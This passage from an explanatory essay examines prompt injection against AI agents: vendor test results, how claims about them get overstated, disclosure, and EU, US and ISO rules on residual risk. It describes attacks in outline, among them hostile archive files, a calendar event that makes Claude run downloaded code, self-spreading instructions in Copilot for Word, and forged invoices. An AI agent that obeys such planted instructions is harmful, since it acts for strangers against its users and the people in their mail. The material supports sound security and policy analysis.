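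The post already contained evidence against such a broad reading. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks, and the classifier still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose documentation includes an instruction for the agent to run it as a routine step before testing.

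Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he says works 80 per cent of the time. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison explains that Claude downloads an archive and runs ordinary-looking code, which loads a hostile file from the archive without Claude noticing. Willison accepted a reader's objection that this is not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeys instructions planted by the attacker. Trajectory Labs' result of zero may therefore still be correct for the attacks it tested, but Rehberger's attack can run a hostile file on a user's computer.

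Willison had been more cautious about a similar result in June. Fernando Irarrázaval had invited people to email OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 and had standing rules not to disclose credentials or run commands because of an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison took this as a sign that developers' training was working, but wrote that it "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. He still advised against any production system in which a hijacking could cause irreversible damage.

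An accurate version of Wu's remark would be much longer:

In July 2026, a company that Anthropic hired tested Claude Code with auto mode on, using 72 scenarios with instructions planted in outside content. The company ran each scenario ten times, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. It had developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to these three. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, as many as 4 per cent of those situations could be vulnerable. The result is little evidence of how safe the agent is from false invoices, or from hostile files that run without giving it an instruction. It is safer to keep credentials the task does not need out of the agent's reach, and to review high-stakes changes yourself.

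The 4 per cent comes from the rule of three, applied to 72 scenarios.

Another common error is to credit the model with a result that depended on safeguards. The Decoder ran the headline "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection", although its article explains that the result of zero successful attacks requires auto mode. The evidence does support the title of Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

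Anthropic blurred the same distinction in its post on auto mode. Trajectory Labs had used its own software to connect the agents to a browser, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Anthropic concluded that readers should treat the results as "a measurement of the underlying model". But auto mode is also a safeguard, and it was on when the attack success rate was zero. With auto mode off, attacks on the same models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average.

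The difference was tiny in that test, but it can be large. VentureBeat points out that Opus 4.8's safeguarded browser rate of 0.5 per cent applied to Anthropic's own products. Companies that built agents on the model through Anthropic's API did not get those safeguards, so the unprotected model's rate of 31.5 per cent was closer to theirs.

Omitting a qualifier such as "Opus-class" can have a similar effect. In its card, Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most robust "Opus-class" model, while Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet". Opus 5 did lead on Gray Swan's benchmark, but without safeguards the smaller Sonnet 5 did better on both coding (0.31 per cent against 0.56) and browsing (0.93 per cent against 3.70).

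A table near the end of Anthropic's containment post overstates how well Cowork's sandbox limits a hijacked Claude. The table gives the blast radius as the "mounted workspace", meaning the folder the user has chosen. In the main text, Anthropic writes that a hijacked Claude can reach only that folder "until the user adds connectors", but the table omits this condition. Once a user connects a mailbox, a hijacked agent can also read and send mail through it, and the virtual machine does not prevent this because the mail is on another company's servers. Some connectors run on the user's own computer, and Anthropic moved those outside the virtual machine too. An accurate entry would be "the chosen folder, plus everything that the connected accounts and tools allow".

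Calling a system "provably secure" without stating what the proof assumes also overstates its protection. Anthropic and OpenAI make no such claim in these statements. The nearest case is the title of the CaMeL research paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A vendor that quoted only this title would be promising customers protection that CaMeL's developers never claimed, because they did not design it to catch a falsified bill.

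Shortening a test result can also make a product look worse than it is. VentureBeat's comparison of AI labs' prompt injection metrics reports that Anthropic's browser agent was hijacked "before safeguards engaged", which could suggest that the safeguards responded too late. Anthropic had actually switched them off to measure the model alone. *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics*, a news summary of the comparison, makes a different error and understates the hijacking rate. It reports that attackers hijacked the agent in 31 per cent of scenarios, but that was the share of attempts. At least one attempt succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios, or 63 per cent.

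### Whether admitting a limit justifies a release

When Anthropic announced its Chrome pilot in August 2025, it disclosed that 11.2 per cent of test attacks still succeeded with its new safeguards on. Willison called that "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble seeing how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also described Anthropic's approach as the most open-eyed he had seen, so his objection was to the release rather than the disclosure.

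The 11.2 per cent rate was measured in a mode that Anthropic did not recommend, in which Claude acts without asking. By default, users chose which sites Claude could visit and confirmed high-risk actions. The rate under the default settings would have depended partly on how carefully users read the requests, and Anthropic's later figures on approvals suggest that many don't read them carefully.

In May 2026, Anthropic gave a more general defence of releasing imperfect agents. It argues that as agents become able to do work that once took a person or a team, people lose more by not using them, which favours release as long as engineers can limit the possible damage. It cites Claude Mythos Preview as a model it held back, in April, because the damage it could do was too great.

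That example shows that developers don't always release an agent after admitting a risk, but it doesn't settle who should weigh the risk against the benefit. The developer earns money from the release and also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Users can accept some of that risk for themselves, but not for the people whose messages are in their mailboxes. Nolan (2025) interviewed Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security for *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Eriksen thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. He first wanted much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

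A related complaint is that warnings make users responsible for the developer's problem. OpenAI tells people to limit an agent's access, review its requests for confirmation and avoid broad instructions, but concedes that these precautions "may not prevent every prompt injection". VentureBeat reports that Willison thinks it is unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate an injection.

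OpenAI's own demonstration supports the complaint. The user whose agent sent the resignation letter had asked for an out-of-office reply, which is the kind of specific request OpenAI recommends. Staying logged out would have prevented the attack, but only by keeping the agent out of the mailbox it needed for the task. The remaining protection was the confirmation request. Withholding access is still worthwhile where the task allows it, because it works even if the user never notices an attack.

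Anthropic partly accepts the complaint. In its view, developers can judge the commands Claude Code proposes, but an office worker using Cowork shouldn't have to, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary. Administrators still decide which local connectors to allow, and those connectors are outside the boundary.

Developers have a reason to keep some details private, because attackers read the same documents as customers. Anthropic specified, when it asked Mythos 5 to review the Opus 5 card, that the published text should not draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model. OpenAI keeps its agents' full reasoning from outsiders, which gives its own automated attacker an advantage over criminals. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the text of a working attack until there is a fix, but a weaker reason to withhold success rates. A table of rates might help an attacker choose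 the most vulnerable target, but anyone with an account can find that out by experiment.

Withholding an attack method is harder to justify when no complete fix arrives. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a new document and copy the instructions into it, so they spread from file to file. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, and Willison reports that no mitigation covered the whole class of attack. Publishing the method helped attackers, but it also gave users a reason to be careful about which documents they let Copilot draw on. Outsiders often reveal such limits. For example, Nolan reports that Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet.

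Candour can also damage a company's reputation. Anthropic's 31.5 per cent was the highest rate any of the four developers had published that spring, and VentureBeat had to explain to its readers that this counted in Anthropic's favour because the others had published nothing comparable. OpenAI's December admission led to an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025). Nobody had reported any specific harm, but the OECD classed the matter as a hazard because its definition covers credible risks. A company that kept quiet about the same weakness would have given the database less to record.

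Buyers can change this incentive. VentureBeat suggests that they ask every vendor for attack success rates by surface, with and without safeguards, and for a description of the attacker. If enough buyers did, leaving the answer blank would hurt a vendor more than reporting a bad number. A shared test would also help. Anthropic and OpenAI now both report results from Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic tested models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

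## What guidance, law and vulnerability reporting ask for

Buyers can press developers for better figures, but developers can refuse. Official guidance, technical standards and law could require disclosure. As of December 2026, the clearest requirement to tell users about attacks that a developer can't prevent is in a voluntary European standard. The closest legal duties are in the EU's AI Act, but they don't apply until December 2027 and won't cover most agents that handle email and invoices. American law imposes no general duty to disclose the risk, but it prohibits misleading claims about security.

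### Advice to the people who own the risk

In his NCSC post, David C wants security teams and "those owning the risk" to know that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" whatever product they buy. Risk owners are the people who decide whether an organisation accepts a risk and who answer for the result. He warns against some suppliers: "Beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection". He prefers suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

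David C also suggests that risk owners judge the stakes without an attack success rate, by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker with the payment assistant's tools could read the company's mailbox and pay out $20,000 a day. If the company couldn't tolerate that even with safeguards, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. This advice works well for an organisation with a security team, but someone who uses a browser agent at home has no risk owner to consult, and David C doesn't discuss who should warn home users.

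The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies wrote stricter guidance, which CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Read literally, this advice rules out the payment assistant, because a company mailbox contains confidential material and a bank transfer is hard to reverse. It would also rule out much of what people do with Copilot, Cowork and Atlas.

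The agencies say an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat, "leveraging its legitimate access" to take data while the agent appears to work normally. They tell organisations to settle in writing who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In an appendix, they add that a system should include only components whose risks the owner "fully understands and accepts".

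People can accept a risk only if someone has described it to them, so this advice depends on developers being candid. But the agencies' long list of practices for developers and vendors covers testing, logging and identity without including a practice of telling end users what risk remains.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its first list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first entry, agent goal hijack, covers cases where hidden prompts turned assistants into "silent exfiltration engines". The second is closer to misuse within the permissions users granted. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks, in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, summarises it as agents that "misuse legitimate tools" because of manipulated prompts or privileges.

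According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. For example, a company could let the payment assistant keep its access to the bank but not let it decide alone which invoices are genuine. OWASP's categories give developers and customers common names for these attacks, but they don't measure how much risk a particular product carries.

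NIST, the US federal standards institute, asked the public for information about agent security, including indirect prompt injection. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that agents present new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards, but the summary itself imposes no requirements.

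Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in responses to NIST's request for information. They include a deterministic layer to enforce policy, narrowly scoped credentials, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and standardised evaluation. The list doesn't include a statement of remaining risk for users, although standardised evaluation would make such statements easier to compare.

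The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, told NIST in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that "significant gaps in guidance remain", particularly on how to grant agents access to tools. Customers are therefore responsible for limiting access with guidance that developers themselves consider incomplete.

### A standard that requires disclosure

In April 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification for AI security, TS 104 223, which David C uses to organise his advice. In December it turned the specification into a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. ETSI gives the risk of indirect prompt injection as one reason to treat AI differently from other software.

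The standard divides responsibility between developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and system operators, who deploy it. If developers identify a threat they can't resolve, they "shall" tell system operators, who "shall" tell end users, including employees and consumers. The communication "should include detailed descriptions of the risks, potential impacts, and recommended actions".

This fits in-scope misuse well. A developer that knows its agent can't recognise a well-forged invoice would have to tell the company that deploys it, and that company would have to tell the employee who asks the agent to pay the bills. A firm that both builds an agent and runs it for customers, as Anthropic does with Cowork, must tell users itself.

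The wording weakens the duty, because "shall" marks a requirement in ETSI's standards and "should" marks a recommendation. Anyone claiming to follow the standard must therefore warn of the threat, but need not describe it in detail. A company could arguably comply with a single line saying that agents may be manipulated.

Other provisions fill part of the gap. Operators have to give users guidance that highlights "limitations and potential failure modes", tell them before updating a model, and proactively explain any security-relevant update. Those explanations would help customers who never reopen a system card. Developers should also share their test findings with operators.

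ETSI acknowledges in its standard that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place, but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The standard covers every kind of deployed agent and excludes only systems built purely for research. Its main weakness is that compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

### What EU law will require

The AI Act makes the same idea a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate. It must also give information to deployers, the organisations that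 use the system.

Nobody can fully prevent hijacking, but that is a weak argument for excluding it from this duty. Paragraph 3 of the article, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, and a risk that can't be eliminated may still be mitigated. For example, a spending limit reduces the harm from a hijacked payment agent, and a clear warning is technical information.

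Article 13 comes closest in law to requiring a statement of residual risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must give the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. If a provider's own tests show that ten times as many attacks succeed within 15 attempts as on the first, repetition is such a circumstance, and publishing only the first-attempt figure would be hard to justify.

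Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The Commission says in a non-binding summary on its *Article 15* page that providers should guard against threats such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an injected instruction is much the same as an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a model go wrong.

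None of these three articles applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

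The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for how much risk of hijacking is acceptable, and for now would have to judge that themselves.

The larger gap is in coverage, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their use and hardly at all by what they can access. Annex III includes recruitment, so a tool that scores CVs, like the one in David C's example, would normally count as high-risk. Most programming agents would not, and neither would an assistant that pays invoices, even if a hijacking could cost its owner $20,000 a day.

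A different part of the AI Act already requires companies that make general-purpose models to give firms building on those models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. This could help a firm building an agent on Claude or GPT, but the rule doesn't require that firm to pass the information on to users.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover more agents, because it applies to software and devices that connect to a network, including desktop applications and browsers. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to tell users about any known or foreseeable circumstance, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. A manufacturer that knows a stranger's email can take over its desktop agent would seem to have to tell users so.

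The same law prohibits manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to their assessment of the risks. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. If ordinary susceptibility to prompt injection counts, probably no one could lawfully sell a general-purpose agent. Regulators are more likely to treat this susceptibility as a risk that manufacturers must reduce and explain, but the wording is open to dispute.

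### American law on security claims

The United States has no comparable rule for agents in general. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A developer may comply with Section 5 without making any claims about prompt injection, but it needs evidence if it promises complete protection.

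The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools and other venues, shows how this applies to a product that detects threats. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. At one school, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. In a settlement announced in November 2024, Evolv agreed to stop making such claims, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts.

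A filter sold as able to "stop" prompt injection would be open to the same complaint because, like Evolv's scanners, it has to detect something an adversary is trying to hide and will miss some of it. The FTC's approach was limited in that it acted after customers had relied on the claims, and its order covered what Evolv said about its scanners but set no minimum detection rate.

The table compares the reach of these laws.

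| Law | When it applies | Agents it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products | Agents in high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Most agents for email, payments, browsing and programming |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 for new models | Any agent built on such a model, through the model's developer | Information for end users |
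| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027, with some reporting duties since September 2026 | Networked software sold in the EU, with the cloud functions it depends on | Agents offered purely as online services |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Now | Any agent sold to American customers with misleading claims | Agents whose developers make no misleading claim or omission |

### How medical-device makers disclose residual risk

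Medical device makers have long had to deal with risks they can't remove. ISO 14971, their international risk management standard, uses the same order of measures that now appears in the AI Act. A manufacturer first tries to make the design safe, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and then provides safety information and training. It assesses the remaining risk against criteria it set beforehand. If it judges the overall residual risk acceptable given the device's benefits, it must tell users about the significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device.

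ISO's guidance on the standard distinguishes two kinds of information that AI developers often treat as one. Information for safety covers what users should do or avoid. Disclosure of residual risk covers what could still happen, so that users can decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. For example, the documents for an artificial hip may give the surgeon instructions for fitting it and also disclose that some implants loosen even when fitted correctly.

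OpenAI's advice to stay logged out of websites and check confirmation requests is information for safety. OpenAI also discloses that these precautions may not prevent every injection, but it doesn't state the likely harm or how often it occurs. For the payment assistant, a fuller disclosure might read: "Even if you follow these instructions, the assistant may pay a convincing false invoice from an approved vendor. You could lose up to $20,000 a day this way until someone notices."

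ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to collect information after a device goes on sale and to reassess the risk if something new emerges. This would suit agents, since new attacks keep appearing. The comparison with medical devices is weaker in two other respects. Past failures of hip implants are a fair guide to future ones, whereas attackers change their methods once a defence works. A medical device also has a defined purpose, while the maker of a general-purpose agent often doesn't know what customers will connect to it.

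The developer therefore can't work out the possible loss by itself. In its guide for security teams, OpenAI says that a provider that runs the agent platform is largely responsible for the security of the service, while the customer decides what the agent may access and when it needs approval. OpenAI suggests that customers identify the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A developer can disclose which kinds of attack still work, but only the customer can supply the $20,000 figure.

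### When a hijacking counts as a vulnerability

Outside researchers find many of these weaknesses first, and the developer must then decide whether each one is a flaw to fix or a limit to disclose. A flaw often receives a CVE number. The CVE Program defines vulnerabilities to include conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A hijacked agent that stays within its permissions breaks no explicit access rule, but most users would say they had an implicit rule against strangers directing their agent.

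Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE number even though it had fixed Copilot on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. It had announced in 2024 that, for transparency, it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. The gaps in the link filter and the Teams preview service were identifiable defects that Microsoft could fix without removing Copilot's access to email.

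Anthropic made the opposite decision about an attack on Claude's desktop extensions, which connect the Claude application to other programs and accounts. The security company LayerX published the attack in February 2026. An attacker puts instructions in a calendar event. When the user asks Claude to check the calendar and take care of what it finds, Claude downloads the attacker's code and uses another extension to run it. LayerX rated the problem 10 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic declined to fix it on the grounds that it fell outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against.

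Anthropic reasoned that no boundary had failed, because users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them, and the extensions run on the user's own computer with the user's own privileges. LayerX objected that someone who connects a calendar and a tool for running commands doesn't expect an event written by a stranger to control the tool. Claude had linked a fairly harmless source of information to a very powerful action, and nothing in the software prevented it.

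Anthropic is right that the user had granted the access, which makes this in-scope misuse. But software outside the model could still require the user's approval whenever Claude tries to run a command after reading a calendar. Users would face more interruptions and might approve some attacks anyway, so Anthropic could reasonably decide against this safeguard, but that would be a product decision, since the safeguard is possible.

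A workable test is whether the agent crossed a boundary that the developer had promised or users could reasonably expect, and whether the developer could restore that boundary and keep the agent useful. The theft of files from Cowork meets both conditions, because Anthropic had promised to confine the agent and could check whose key it was using. A false invoice from an approved vendor fails the second, because an agent that rejects every claim in an invoice can't pay bills. The calendar attack is a borderline case that depends on how much inconvenience users would accept.

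A practical reason to give the disputed attacks CVE numbers too is that security teams search for those numbers, and an administrator may never hear about an attack that doesn't have one. The main objection is that people expect a numbered flaw to have a patch, and they could not act on a permanent entry for every agent that can be deceived. It would be more useful to number specific routes, such as the one from a calendar event to a command, and to describe the general weakness in the product's documentation.

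Developers also have an interest in the outcome. Many large vendors, including Microsoft, assign CVE numbers for their own products, so the company that would have to fix a reported problem usually makes the first decision about whether it is a vulnerability. Researchers can dispute that decision through the CVE Program or, as LayerX did, publish their findings.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Whether a developer classifies an attack as a vulnerability or a known limit therefore has legal consequences in Europe. A developer that considers the attack a known limit might not report it, even though it can still meet the law's broad definition of a vulnerability. The developer also may not find out that anyone has used the attack,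 because a hijacked agent's logs look normal.

ETSI's standard partly covers reports that a developer declines. It requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which could state how they treat attacks that use only granted access. If a developer declines a report because it can't resolve the threat, it must tell operators about the threat, and operators must tell users. This rule doesn't apply if the developer could resolve the threat but chooses not to, as may be the case with the calendar attack. Operators would still have to mention such an attack in their guidance to users if it counts as a limitation or potential failure mode.

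### A checklist for an honest statement

A developer or a company deploying an agent could use these sources to draft its statement:

- **What can still happen.** Say that hijacking remains possible with every safeguard on, and don't claim to "stop" it (David C, and the FTC's case against Evolv).
- **How bad it could be.** Name the most serious action the agent can complete before an independent check, or explain how the customer can work this out (OpenAI).
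- **What the tests showed.** Give the level of security tested and any known circumstance that changes it, such as repeated attempts or a safeguard that is off by default (Article 13 of the AI Act).
- **What users should do, and what remains if they do it.** Keep the precautions separate from the disclosure of residual risk (ISO 14971).
- **What not to use the agent for.** Rule out tasks whose owners couldn't bear the remaining risk, and treat sensitive data and high-risk work with particular caution (Australian Signals Directorate, David C).
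- **Who is responsible.** State which controls the developer runs, which ones the customer has to set, and who in the organisation accepts the remaining risk (OpenAI, Australian Signals Directorate).
- **How to report an attack.** Publish a disclosure policy, and tell users about threats that the developer can't resolve (ETSI).
- **What has changed.** Notify existing users of security-relevant updates instead of relying on them to reread the documentation (ETSI).
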